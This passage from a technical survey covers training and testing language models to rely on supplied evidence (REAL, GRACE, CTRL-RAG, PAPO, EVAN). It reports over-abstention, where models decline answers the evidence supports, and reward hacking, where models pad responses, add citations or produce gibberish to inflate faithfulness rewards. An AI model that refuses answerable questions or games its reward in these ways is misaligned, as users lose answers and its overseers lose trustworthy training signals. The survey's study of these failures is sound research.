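Here d measures how much the model's probabilities for the possible answers differ between the two prompts. One measure they use, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the probabilities are identical and at most 1. A one-sided paired t-test checks whether the average Δ is greater than zero, which would mean that the edit under study changes the probabilities more than rewording does. The share of answers that change is a single number for a whole dataset, so for that measure they instead resample the prompts 1,000 times and count how often the edit under study fails to change more answers than rewording does.

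Yang and colleagues applied the method to an earlier study of 100 patient descriptions, which had reported that models were sensitive to gender and writing style. They ran 120 tests, covering four kinds of edit, three questions, two Llama models and five measures. Only five were significant after correction for the number of tests. All five involved the smaller model and an edit that added expressive language such as "really" and exclamation marks, so none involved gender.

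The method can detect real effects. For the question "Is this patient male?", changing the patient's gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger model's. Adding one year to the patient's age had no clear effect on the answers.

Repeating the original prompt is a weaker control than rewording it, because repetition accounts only for chance variation between runs. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit's effect exceeded that variation, but in 12 of those 14 it was no larger than the effect of rewording.

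The comparison with rewording works particularly well for swaps, because both replace some words with others. It is less complete for deletions, because rewording leaves no gap and barely changes the length, so the tester also needs the equal-length control. The t-test requires the model's probabilities, but the comparison of changed answers does not.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the model ignored the edit. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their medical datasets were small and that rewording can slightly change the meaning, such as by making a patient sound less reliable. These changes in meaning increase the effect of rewording, so a real but modest effect of the evidence may not exceed it.

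## Training on examples with the evidence removed or altered

Developers can also train a model on the deletions and swaps they use to test it. They show the model the same question twice, once with the evidence intact and once with it removed or altered. The target (the output that training makes more likely) is the right answer when the evidence is intact, abstention when it is removed, and the answer the new evidence supports when it is altered. With the memo about the Lisbon office, the model would learn to answer "€41,200" from the full memo, and either to abstain when the key sentence is missing or to answer "€57,900" when the memo gives that figure. Unlike SelfCite, this training changes the answers themselves.

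Ordinary fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a task, usually includes only examples with their evidence intact. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering*, point out that this doesn't determine how the model behaves without evidence. Two models that give the same answers whenever the evidence is present do equally well in training, even if one abstains without evidence and the other guesses.

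### Unanswerable questions and missing facts

An early version of the idea changed the questions and kept the evidence. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added over 50,000 unanswerable questions to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Crowdworkers wrote them to look like answerable ones, so a system had to check whether the paragraph contained an answer. A strong system with an F1 score of 86% on the old version scored 66% on the new one.

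In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (2020), Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues removed evidence from questions that require two facts. One question asks which country became independent in the year the Cold War started. A model can answer "India" without finding out when the Cold War started if India is the only country in the text with a date of independence. The researchers therefore added copies of each question with one of the facts missing, and gave credit only if the model recognised that these copies lacked enough evidence for an answer. When a model was trained on this version, the score it could reach through such shortcuts fell by 19 F1 points.

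In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) applied the method to fact-checking. They deleted sentences or small phrases from the evidence and found that models detected a missing date 63% of the time but a missing adverb only 21% of the time. Because a deletion doesn't always remove something essential, they used the agreement of three models to label whether the remaining text was sufficient for each training example. Training on these examples improved the detection of insufficient evidence by up to 17.8 F1 points and fact-checking by up to 2.6.

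### REAL

REAL (Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning) is the training method that Deng and colleagues published alongside Fact-Ablated Evaluation, their test that repeatedly deletes the sentences a model cites. Each training example consists of a claim, a document, the correct verdict and the sentences that justify it. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, has two terms:

loss = −log P(correct verdict and evidence sentences | claim, full document) − log P("not enough information" and no sentences | claim, document without the evidence sentences)

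Suppose the model gives the correct output a probability of 0.90 with the full document, but gives "not enough information" only 0.05 after the deletion. The first term is 0.11 and the second is 3.00, so almost all of the loss comes from the second. Ordinary fine-tuning has only the first term, so its loss would already be low and further training would change the model little.

The second term assumes that the deletion removes all the evidence, but the annotations are incomplete. Deng and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and Qwen-2.5-32B search each document independently for further evidence, and added the sentences that at least two of them chose. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on FEVER alone and kept three other datasets for testing.

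The table shows results on FEVER. Immediate Sensitivity is the share of the original accuracy that the model loses after the first deletion. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Immediate Sensitivity | Accuracy after first deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 83.08 | 43.79 | 46.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 96.18 | 10.75 | 85.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning with the added evidence sentences | 96.06 | 10.80 | 85.7 |
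| REAL without the added evidence sentences | 94.28 | 98.82 | 1.1 |
| REAL | 95.66 | 99.06 | 0.9 |

Ordinary fine-tuning and REAL produce models that are almost equally accurate on the full documents but respond in opposite ways to deletion. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model 13 points more accurate and much less sensitive to deletion than before training. It was slightly more accurate than REAL, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would prefer it. The added sentences made almost no difference to sensitivity, so the deletion examples account for the change.

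### A verdict the model may have unlearned

The score of 10.75 may understate how much the ordinarily fine-tuned model depended on the evidence. FEVER includes claims labeled "not enough information", but they come without a document, and Deng and colleagues left them out to avoid adding a search step. They describe ordinary fine-tuning as using only claims paired with their annotated evidence, so every target was apparently "support" or "refute". Training on thousands of such examples makes any other verdict very unlikely, so the model could have detected that the evidence was missing and still have had almost no chance of answering "not enough information".

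The results fit this explanation. The model's accuracy was about 86% after the first deletion and after the fourth, as expected if it never abstains. But a model that had learned to judge claims without evidence would produce the same pattern. Atanasova and colleagues cite a 2019 finding that models trained on FEVER can verify claims from their wording alone, so the model may also have learned this shortcut during fine-tuning.

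Counting the model's verdicts after each deletion would help separate the two explanations. Deng and colleagues report how often the untrained models and the REAL model switched between "support" and "refute", but not how often the ordinarily fine-tuned model did. The starting model is a safer baseline for sensitivity because it could still abstain, at least until someone repeats the comparison with "not enough information" among the ordinary training targets. REAL raised the starting model's score by 55 points, while the gap between REAL and ordinary fine-tuning was 88 points.

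An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests how much the missing option could matter. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on questions from four datasets. Each question appeared in three versions: with documents that supported the right answer, with those documents plus distracting ones, and with only the distracting ones. The model was trained to give the right answer in the first two cases and to answer "Insufficient information" in the third. They also tried several variants, including one that taught the model to abstain using documents from a different question.

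| Training | Correct with supporting documents (%) | Answered without them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None, but with an instruction to abstain | 30.06 | 33.15 |
| Answers only | 66.13 | 100 |
| Answers, and abstention on another question's documents | 65.62 | 66.58 |
| Answers, and abstention on the same question's distracting documents | 66.13 | 0 |
| Abstention only | 0 | 0 |

Training the model to abstain when given another question's documents added the missing option, but the model still answered two-thirds of the questions it should have declined. On TriviaQA, where answers are often memorable, it answered 99.22% of them. The model abstained reliably only when it was trained on documents about the same question with the support removed. If fact-checking works similarly, restoring the missing verdict would make the ordinarily fine-tuned model more sensitive to deletion, but still much less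 sensitive than REAL. This inference is tentative because the tasks and models differ.

### Transfer to other datasets

The REAL model also responded strongly to deletion on two datasets it had not seen in training, Climate-FEVER (claims about climate change) and Check-COVID (claims from news about COVID-19).

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning (%) | Accuracy, REAL (%) | Immediate Sensitivity, ordinary | Immediate Sensitivity, REAL |
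|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 90.04 | 89.39 | 9.77 | 92.19 |
| Climate-FEVER | 84.45 | 74.86 | 3.92 | 95.58 |
| Check-COVID | 87.91 | 88.90 | 9.24 | 92.64 |

REAL's main drawback is that it is 9.6 points less accurate on Climate-FEVER. That dataset supplies isolated sentences from several sources, whereas the others supply coherent documents. A model that has learned to abstain when a document has a gap might treat these sentences as incomplete and abstain. Deng and colleagues do not say how many of the errors were abstentions, so this explanation is a guess.

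Part of the gap may also come from guessing. Before any evidence is deleted, the test counts every abstention as an error, so a model that never abstains gets credit for lucky guesses. A stricter measure counts a verdict only if the model also cites at least one annotated sentence. On that measure, REAL scores 68.69% on Climate-FEVER and ordinary fine-tuning scores 61.85%. But ordinary fine-tuning with the added evidence sentences scores 74.86%, so training on the deletion examples still appears to lower the score on this dataset.

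These tests change the subject of the claims but not the way evidence goes missing, which Li and colleagues tested separately. Their model answered only 0.10% of the questions when a different search method failed to find the supporting documents, but 83.07% when they kept one supporting document and removed others that the answer also required. It had apparently learned to recognise a failed search rather than to judge whether the documents were enough. Trivedi and colleagues' 2020 examples, with one of two facts missing, cover this case. REAL may leave the same gap because it deletes all the known evidence in every negative example.

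### When deletion leaves evidence behind

Incomplete annotation can teach a model to abstain when it should answer. Suppose a document states in two places that Queen formed in London, and the annotators marked only the first as evidence. Deleting the marked sentence leaves a document that still supports the claim, but the training target is "not enough information". Training on such examples penalises the model for a correct verdict and pushes it to ignore valid evidence.

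Deng and colleagues see signs of this harm in how well the model finds evidence. Without the sentences added by the three models, REAL's F1 score for choosing evidence on Climate-FEVER drops from 66.68 to 41.26. But the added sentences improve ordinary fine-tuning almost as much, from 44.72 to 66.65, and ordinary fine-tuning deletes no evidence, so it can't teach the model to abstain wrongly. Most of the improvement must therefore come from showing the model more complete lists of evidence to cite.

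Accuracy gives a better comparison. If wrong abstentions lower accuracy, the added sentences should raise it more when training includes deletions. The table gives the change in accuracy from using the added sentences, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | REAL |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | −0.12 | +1.38 |
| SciFact | +1.03 | +1.42 |
| Climate-FEVER | +0.34 | −2.54 |
| Check-COVID | +3.17 | +5.45 |

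Three of the four datasets show the expected pattern, by margins of 0.4 to 2.3 points, but Climate-FEVER shows the reverse. All the training runs used the same random seed, so nobody knows how much these figures would vary by chance. The mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence that it did much damage here. A majority vote may also miss some copies of a fact, as Deng and colleagues acknowledge.

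### Training on swaps

Swapping the answer in a passage for a different one avoids the need for an abstention target, because the altered passage still supports a definite answer. Longpre and colleagues showed in 2021 that adding such passages to the training data made T5 rely much less on memorised answers. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) provides material for doing this on a larger scale, with 99,094 examples built from SQuAD and TriviaQA without human editing. Its entity substitution method replaces answers with entries from a bank of 76,953 names, dates and numbers. The method works for 57% of the original questions and fails mostly when the answer is something else, such as a descriptive phrase.

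Ju and colleagues' quality checks cover the form of the examples more than whether they make sense. In a sample of 200 passages from the SQuAD half, all contained the new answer and none still contained the old one. But in one printed example from the TriviaQA half, the actor David Soul is born in "Amritsar, Illinois", and in another the target is "Sri Lanka" although the altered excerpt still names the Maldives. Training on an example like the second teaches a model to give an answer that its passage doesn't support. Ju and colleagues did not train a model on the data, so its effect is unknown.

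*COFFEQA* (Kehelella and Dutta, 2026) trains models on passages altered to support a different answer. It uses these passages in distillation, where a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". GPT-4o-mini picks an alternative answer and edits the passage as little as possible to support it. The method keeps the new passage only if the teacher gives the intended answer and that answer is more predictable with the passage than without it. The second condition removes cases that the teacher could have answered from the question alone. With 32 pairs of original and altered passages, T5 students scored 8.77 points higher on TriviaQA, by exact match with the reference answer, than students trained only on originals. This score measures accuracy, not how much the students' answers depended on the passages.

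A model can learn to follow a passage without learning to keep its own knowledge separate. *Understanding QA generation* (2026) trained BanglaT5, a Bangla-language model, on original and altered passages and scored its answers by how close they were in meaning to the expected ones. The model scored 0.87 when it had to answer from an altered passage and 0.23 when it had to answer from its own knowledge despite the altered passage.

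Swap training can also interfere with questions that require both the supplied text and the model's own knowledge. For example, to say which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if it stood in Rome, a model has to accept the premise and recall that Rome is in Italy. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) found that simple fine-tuning on such premises led models to adopt shortcuts or damaged their existing knowledge. Some models ignored the premise, and others relied on it too heavily.

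### Abstaining or following

Training on deletions and training on swaps leave different cases uncovered, as the memo example shows.

| Memo | Target in deletion training | Target in swap training |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | "€41,200" | "€41,200" |
| Key sentence removed | Abstain | None |
| Figure changed to €57,900 | None | "€57,900" |

A model trained only on deletions could learn to check whether the memo has a sentence about next year's budget without reading the figure closely, at least where it already knows the answer. If it were trained only on swaps, it could learn to copy whatever figure looks most like a budget, and it would not be trained to abstain when the right one is missing. Using both kinds of example prevents both problems, though a model could still fail on partial evidence.

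The two methods differ most when a document is wrong. Swap training rewards the model for repeating false or even absurd statements, such as "Amritsar, Illinois", which is also an objection to swap tests. Deletion training does not teach the model to repeat whatever a document says. Li and colleagues go further and count a document as support only if it backs the correct answer, so the model should abstain when a document backs only a wrong one. But if nothing in the documents shows that the answer is wrong, the model can recognise the error only from prior knowledge, and its decision to abstain then depends on more than the evidence.

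### Abstaining too often

Over-abstention means declining to answer when the evidence is sufficient. Some models do this without special training. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on 25.9% of the questions it had enough information to answer, and Llama-3.1-8B on 21.3%.

Training a model to abstain can make it abstain too often, because abstaining is easier than answering. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) explains that when evidence is missing, a model earns a reward just by declining, but when evidence is present, it must both accept the evidence and answer correctly. Suppose a correct answer and a correct abstention each earn 1 point, and everything else earns 0. If the evidence is sufficient with probability p, and the model then answers correctly with probability q, answering earns pq on average and abstaining earns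 1 − p. Answering therefore earns more only if p is greater than 1/(1 + q). For a weak model with q = 0.5, p must be above about 67%. To counter this, the paper adds irrelevant passages to sufficient evidence during training, so that the model also learns to answer from noisy evidence.

In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) change the reward used in reinforcement learning, where the model produces several responses and training favours those with higher rewards. They collect passages for each question with five search methods, ranging from a perfect search to a random one. They include the supporting passages in half the examples and replace them with distracting ones in the other half. The number of passages stays the same, so the model can't use it as a clue.

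The model must first declare whether the evidence is sufficient. It earns 0.5 for using the required format and another 1 if the declaration is right. If it correctly declares the evidence sufficient, it also earns a bonus for quoting the right sentences and giving the right answer. Without the bonus, it earns 1.5, the same as for a correct abstention. If p is the probability that the evidence is sufficient and b is the bonus, answering earns more on average than abstaining when p exceeds 1/(2 + b), or 40% if b is 0.5.

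The table gives results on 500 HotpotQA questions, 204 of which came without all the supporting passages. Another model judged the responses. TrustAlign and ARENA are earlier training methods.

| Model | Correct when evidence was sufficient (%) | Recognised insufficient evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 89.53 | 60.78 |
| Qwen3-4B, TrustAlign | 11.49 | 96.57 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARENA | 90.54 | 38.73 |
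| Qwen3-4B, GRACE | 91.55 | 66.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 27.36 | 89.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRACE | 88.85 | 44.61 |

TrustAlign, which trains models to abstain unless the documents state the answer, made Qwen decline to answer almost every question. ARENA's reward does not account for missing evidence, and the model trained with it usually answered even when evidence was missing. GRACE slightly improved both Qwen's recognition of insufficient evidence and its rate of correct answers. On QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, however, it raised recognition of insufficient evidence from 42.23% to 74.90%, while correct answers fell from 78.83% to 74.25%. GRACE changed Llama from abstaining too often to abstaining too rarely. Zhao and colleagues did not repeat the training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

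Specialised training doesn't always beat a strong general model. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested Abstain-R1, a small model trained to say "I don't know" and name the missing information. It abstained correctly 87.7% of the time while attempting 73.1% of the questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its rate of correct abstention and attempted 78.7%. The test included retrieved passages, which Abstain-R1 had not received in training.

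GRACE also treats abstention differently from REAL. It lets the model answer from memory, with a warning, after declaring the evidence insufficient, and that answer does not affect the reward. If someone removes the passage about Canberra, a model trained this way can give the same answer as before and add that the documents do not support it. A test that compares only the final answers would find no dependence on the evidence, even though the model correctly reported that the evidence was missing.

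## Rewarding answers that become less likely without the evidence

REAL's training examples specify exactly what the model should output when the evidence is missing. Reinforcement learning needs no such target, because the model writes its own responses and developers only have to score them. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model generates a group of responses to each question, often eight. Each response earns a reward, and training compares it with the rest of the group:

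advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training then raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and two of the eight responses are correct. Each correct response then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58.

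When only correctness is rewarded, a model earns as much for recalling an answer as for finding it in the evidence. If it ignores the passage about Australia and recalls "Canberra", it earns the full reward, and training strengthens whatever led to that answer. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, found signs of this in Search-R1, a model trained to use a search engine by rewarding correct final answers. On HotpotQA, a judge model classified only about 56% of its reasoning steps after a search as making proper use of the results. This figure measures the written reasoning, which is an imperfect guide to what the answers depended on.

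One remedy is to reward an answer for becoming less likely when the evidence is gone. The reward is then based on the gap between two log-probabilities:

gap = log P(answer | question and evidence) − log P(answer | question without the evidence)

This reward uses the gap to change the model's answers, while SelfCite uses a similar gap to choose between citations. *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023) had already used the same gap when generating answers. Its method, context-aware decoding, favours each next token according to how much the context raises that token's probability.

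### Two ways to widen the gap

The gap grows if the answer becomes more likely with the evidence or less likely without it. Suppose a model gives "€41,200" a probability of 0.60 with the memo and 0.05 without it, and training changes one of these probabilities.

| Model | With the memo | Without the memo | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| More likely with the memo | 0.96 | 0.05 | 3.0 |
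| Less likely without the memo | 0.60 | 0.0005 | 7.1 |

Only the change in the second row improves the model's answers. The change in the third row produces a much larger gap, but the model still misses the right figure 40% of the time when it has the memo.

Raising an answer's probability with the evidence from 0.60 can add at most 0.51 to the gap, because a probability can't exceed 1. Lowering its probability without the evidence can add any amount, because the logarithm falls without limit as a probability approaches zero. Once a model reads the evidence fairly well, nearly all the remaining reward comes from lowering the probability without the evidence, which doesn't help the model use the evidence.

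Making an answer less likely without the evidence would be useful if the model abstained instead, as REAL trains it to do. But the gap grows just as much if the probability moves to another invented budget or to gibberish. In the Canberra example, it would also grow if the model became unable to name the capital without a passage. A similar choice arises in decoding. *Grounded Decoding* (2026) promotes tokens that are probable given the retrieved documents, and contrasts this with context-aware decoding, which suppresses tokens that are likely without the documents.

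How exposed a training method is to this problem depends on how it uses the gap. If the gap is only used to score a finished response, GRPO treats the score as a fixed number and adjusts the probability of that response given the evidence. The probability without the evidence may still shift, because the same model produces both probabilities, but training doesn't adjust it directly. If the gap is part of the objective being maximised, training can adjust both directly.

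### CTRL-RAG: scoring finished responses

Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, use the gap as a score for finished responses. They trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on questions that require facts from several documents. The method needs datasets that mark which documents support the answer. It calculates the reward in five steps:

1. The model generates eight responses to a question, with supporting and irrelevant documents in its input.
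2. For each response, the system removes each supporting document in turn and recalculates the response's log-probability. The largest fall is the response's contribution score, and the document that causes it is the most critical one.
3. If the score is 1 or less, the system sets it to zero.
4. It divides the score by √T, where T is the length of the response in tokens.
5. It rescales the scores within the group to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies each by 1 if the response contains the reference answer and by 0 if it does not.

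A score of 1 means that the response is about 2.7 times as likely with the critical document as without it. Tan and colleagues set the threshold at 1 because over 95% of responses below it contained no discernible information from the supporting documents.

The multiplication in the last step prevents the model from earning a reward for faithfully repeating a wrong document. It also gives no reward to a correct answer that doesn't depend on any one document. The overdetermined answer "Canberra" on its own would therefore earn nothing, even if the model had read the passage, and so would an answer that two documents each state.

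The score covers every token of the response, including the reasoning and any citations. Tan and colleagues examined the contributions of individual tokens and found that the high-scoring ones included document numbers as well as facts from the supporting documents. A model could therefore recall an answer from memory, add a quotation and a document number, and still earn a high score, because the added text would be hard to predict without the document.

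### Why longer responses earn more

Since the score adds up the contributions of all the tokens, a model can also raise it by writing longer responses. The table shows the reward for a short and a long response under three rules, assuming each token contributes 0.5.

| Rule | 100 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No correction for length | 50 | 200 |
| Divide by √T | 5 | 10 |
| Divide by T | 0.5 | 0.5 |

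With no correction, the model quickly learned to write long, repetitive responses that hit the maximum length. Dividing by T removed the incentive to do this, but response length stayed the same and the model learned much more slowly. Dividing by √T still favours longer responses, though less strongly, and response length rose at first and then levelled off.

Tan and colleagues also credit the division by √T with discouraging repetition, because tokens contribute less when a response repeats itself. But the division scales every token in a response equally, so it can't explain why the repeated ones score lower. More likely, they score lower because the model can predict them from its own earlier words, with or without the document.

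### What CTRL-RAG improved

The study's most direct test of whether answers depend on the evidence is PRGB, a benchmark that uses placeholders to keep models from answering from memory. The table gives accuracy in percent. Each model either wrote out its reasoning before answering or answered directly.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Correctness reward | Gap reward | Both, multiplied |
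|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, with reasoning | 84.7 | 86.7 | 88.1 | 89.4 |
| 8B, direct | 74.1 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 77.6 |
| 30B, with reasoning | 84.5 | 85.9 | 89.5 | 88.9 |
| 30B, direct | 73.8 | 76.7 | 78.7 | 79.3 |

The gap reward beat the correctness reward by 1.4, 0.0, 3.6 and 2.0 points. Only one of these margins exceeds the 3 points that Tan and colleagues claim in their text for every comparison. The correctness reward also raised every score, by 1.4 to 2.9 points, so rewarding correct answers improves the use of documents somewhat, at least when many training questions are hard to answer without them.

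Multiplying the two rewards was not clearly better than adding them. For the 30B model answering directly, multiplication gave higher accuracy on the other benchmarks (83.7% against 82.7%), but addition did better on PRGB (80.0% against 79.3%).

Tan and colleagues also compared accuracy with and without documents. Their final model scored 0.838 with them and 0.279 without, a difference of 0.559. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, a general-purpose model of the same size, scored 0.720 and 0.291, a difference of 0.429. The two models' training already differed before the gap reward was introduced, so the reward can't account for the whole improvement. During the reinforcement learning itself, the difference grew by only about 6%.

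Almost all of the advantage over the general-purpose model comes from higher accuracy with the documents, which is the useful kind of improvement. Accuracy without them stayed roughly level during training, so there is no sign that the model lost existing knowledge.

A second measurement, perplexity, is harder to interpret. It measures how improbable a text is according to a model. As training went on, the perplexity of the model's responses with all the documents present fell and then levelled off, while their perplexity without the most critical document kept rising. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was relying less on memorised knowledge and more on the documents. But the responses changed during training, and may have come to contain more quotations and document numbers, which would also raise their perplexity without the critical document.

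The gap reward made training fragile. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, but Tan and colleagues had to leave it out because training collapsed within 20 steps at each of the four penalty strengths they tried, with falling rewards and garbled or repetitive output. They attribute the collapse to a conflict between the reward, which changes the model's probabilities, and the penalty, which limits such changes. But every reward conflicts with the penalty in this way, so the explanation is incomplete.

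CTRL-RAG also doesn't solve the problem of wrong documents, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge. Even with the correctness reward included, the model gets no reward for following a wrong document, because the answer is incorrect, and little or none for answering correctly from memory, because the answer doesn't depend on a document. The model therefore learns little about when to trust its own knowledge.

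### PAPO: maximising the gap itself

When the evidence is an image, a developer can hide part of it instead of removing a document. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, first examined 200 errors from a model trained with rewards for correct answers. In 67% of them, the model had misread the image, for example by matching a length to the wrong side of a triangle.

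Their method, PAPO, keeps the reward for correctness and adds a term to the objective, the quantity that training maximises. The term compares the model's probabilities given the full image with those given a copy in which black squares cover a random 60% of the patches:

D = average of log [P(response | question, full image) ÷ P(response | question, masked image)]

The average is over responses the model generates with the full image. D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A large D means hiding most of the image makes the model's responses much less likely. PAPO needs no annotations, but it requires an extra run of the model on each response. Each training step took 19% longer for a 3-billion-parameter model and 42% longer for a 7-billion-parameter model.

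Unlike CTRL-RAG's reward, D is part of the objective, so training can increase it directly by making responses less likely given the masked image, and D has no upper limit. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) considers maximising a similar divergence for another purpose, to keep a model from taking shortcuts based on memorised answers, but rejects the idea for two reasons. The model can make the divergence arbitrarily large by favouring outputs that have almost no probability under the comparison distribution. The measurements also become noisier as responses get longer, which can obscure the rest of the training signal.

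### How training collapses

Wang and colleagues observed such a collapse in the 7-billion-parameter model, which began its answers sensibly but then filled them with irrelevant words and numbers. A judge model rated its responses about 18% less relevant to the question than those of a model trained without D. The divergence also varied 8.4 times as much from token to token, which suggests that the model had learned to inflate D with unpredictable text.

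Collapse was more likely with a larger model, a greater weight on D, or a completely black image in place of the partly masked one. A weight of 0.02 caused the 7-billion-parameter model to collapse but not the smaller one. At 0.04, the smaller model collapsed too, and its average accuracy fell to 34.4%, compared with 47.9% for ordinary training.

Entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, rose during the collapse for both the full and the masked image. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract both entropies from the objective:

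objective = usual objective + γD − η₁ × entropy (full image) − η₂ × entropy (masked image)

The weights γ, η₁ and η₂ set the strength of each term. Penalising entropy discourages unpredictable text. On the 7-billion-parameter model, penalising both entropies prevented the collapse and gave the best accuracy. Penalising only the entropy for the full image also prevented the collapse, while penalising only the entropy for the masked image merely delayed it. Strengthening the penalty for drifting from the starting model also prevented it, although the same kind of penalty had made CTRL-RAG collapse. When the weight on D was 0.04, training still failed even with both entropy terms.

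### How much PAPO gained

Wang and colleagues report average relative gains of 4.4% to 17.5% across their benchmarks. The largest gain is misleading because it comes from a comparison with a model whose training had collapsed. That model was trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no drift penalty and skips questions whose responses are all right or all wrong. The table gives average accuracy in percent for the two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that accepts images.

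| Ordinary training | Size | Accuracy without D | Accuracy with D |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 3B | 47.92 | 49.92 |
| GRPO | 7B | 58.78 | 61.66 |
| GRPO without the drift penalty | 3B | 50.18 | 53.15 |
| GRPO without the drift penalty | 7B | 61.30 | 61.47 |
| DAPO | 3B | 52.40 | 55.24 |
| DAPO (collapsed) | 7B | 55.01 | 63.16 |
| DAPO with an entropy penalty | 7B | 62.27 | 63.16 |

Adding an entropy penalty to DAPO delayed the collapse and raised accuracy from 55.01% to 62.27% without using masked images, which cut PAPO's lead from 8.2 points to 0.9. Dropping the drift penalty from GRPO had a similar effect on the 7-billion-parameter model and left PAPO only 0.2 points ahead. The 3-billion-parameter model gained two to three points in every comparison. The evidence that D helps is therefore fairly consistent for the smaller model, but most of the apparent benefit for the larger one may come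 from more stable training.

The gains were larger on benchmarks where the question's text contains few visual clues, and errors from misreading the image fell by 30.5%, which fits the method's purpose. Wang and colleagues also checked whether the model had simply learned to react to any image. When they attached random noise images to text-only questions, PAPO's accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of ordinary training or above it.

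Masking random patches worked better than masking the most salient ones, which Wang and colleagues identified with a separate vision model. They suggest that hiding whole objects teaches the model to attend to every object, not just the informative ones. Using a completely black image instead raised the 3-billion-parameter model's average only from 47.9% to 48.5%. The model can then increase D by responding to the presence of an image, whatever it shows.

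### EVAN: learning from answers given without the evidence

*Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents EVAN, which uses the gap to choose training examples and decide what to mask, but does not reward the gap itself. EVAN hides the important part of an image, collects a wrong answer the model then gives, and trains the model not to give that answer when the whole image is visible.

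The first step is to find questions whose answers depend on the image. For each question, EVAN calculates the average log-probability per token of a correct response, once with the image and once with a blank one:

image-dependence = (average with image − average with blank image) ÷ (−average with blank image)

The score is 1 if the image makes the response certain and 0 if it makes no difference. Suppose the typical token has a probability of 0.8 with the image and 0.4 with the blank one. The logarithms are −0.22 and −0.92, so the score is 0.76. If the probability with the blank image is 0.75 instead, the score is only 0.22.

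EVAN selects 20% of the training questions by combining each question's overall rank with its rank within its subject category. Taking the highest scores overall would fill more than half the selection with tables and charts, which make up only 16% of the full dataset.

Next, EVAN calculates how strongly each patch of the image affects the image-dependence score and blacks out the most influential half. The model then answers the question two to four more times from the masked image. EVAN discards the correct responses and picks one wrong response at random.

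In one example, a railway timetable shows a train arriving at Burlington at 12:55 p.m. and leaving at 1:10 p.m., so the stop lasts 15 minutes. The mask hid the arrival time and most of the departure time. The model then generated an arrival time of 11:00 p.m. and a departure time of 10:00 p.m., and answered that the stop lasted one hour. Training lowers the probability of this response when the model is given the complete timetable.

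All of EVAN's training updates use the clean image, so it avoids the harmful way of widening the gap, which is to directly make an answer less likely without the evidence. A model that can answer correctly from prior knowledge also keeps that ability, because EVAN penalises only wrong answers.

### Keeping the penalties under control

A response to a masked image can be so strange that penalising it teaches the model nothing. EVAN therefore keeps a wrong response only if the model could plausibly have given it with the clean image. Given the clean image, the wrong response must have a higher average log-probability than the least likely response the model generated from that image, and it must be no longer than the longest of those generated responses. In one training run, 17.1% of the candidates passed both tests.

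In an audit, GPT-5.5 found no gibberish and no descriptions of the mask among 250 responses that had passed the probability test. Of 100 responses that had failed, 30 contained gibberish and 10 described the mask.

EVAN also limits the size of the penalty. The added response receives a negative advantage equal in size to the smallest absolute advantage among the responses to the clean image. With eight clean responses, the penalty is 1.00 if four are correct and 0.38 if one or seven are. It is therefore strongest on questions the model gets right about half the time. Training became unstable late in the run without this limit, and responses grew rapidly longer without the filter.

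### What EVAN gained, and from what

Training with EVAN gave higher average accuracy across nine benchmarks than training with DAPO on the same data. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.6% for a 3-billion-parameter model, from 56.5% to 57.9% at 7 billion, and from 71.9% to 73.0% at 8 billion. The released PAPO models with 3 and 7 billion parameters scored 49.0% and 56.2% in the same evaluation, slightly below DAPO, but their developers had trained them with different settings.

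The improvements are small, but the experiments help to show where they come from. The versions of EVAN in the table all train the 3-billion-parameter model on the same selected questions and differ only in the image used to produce the penalised wrong answers.

| Image that produces the wrong answers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (DAPO alone) | 50.3% |
| Clean image | 50.7% |
| Random half of the patches masked | 50.8% |
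| Completely black image | 50.9% |
| Most influential half of the patches masked | 51.6% |

Penalising extra wrong answers from the clean image accounts for 0.4 points of the 1.3-point gain, and masking random patches adds almost nothing. Most of the gain appears only when the mask covers the patches that matter most for the answer.

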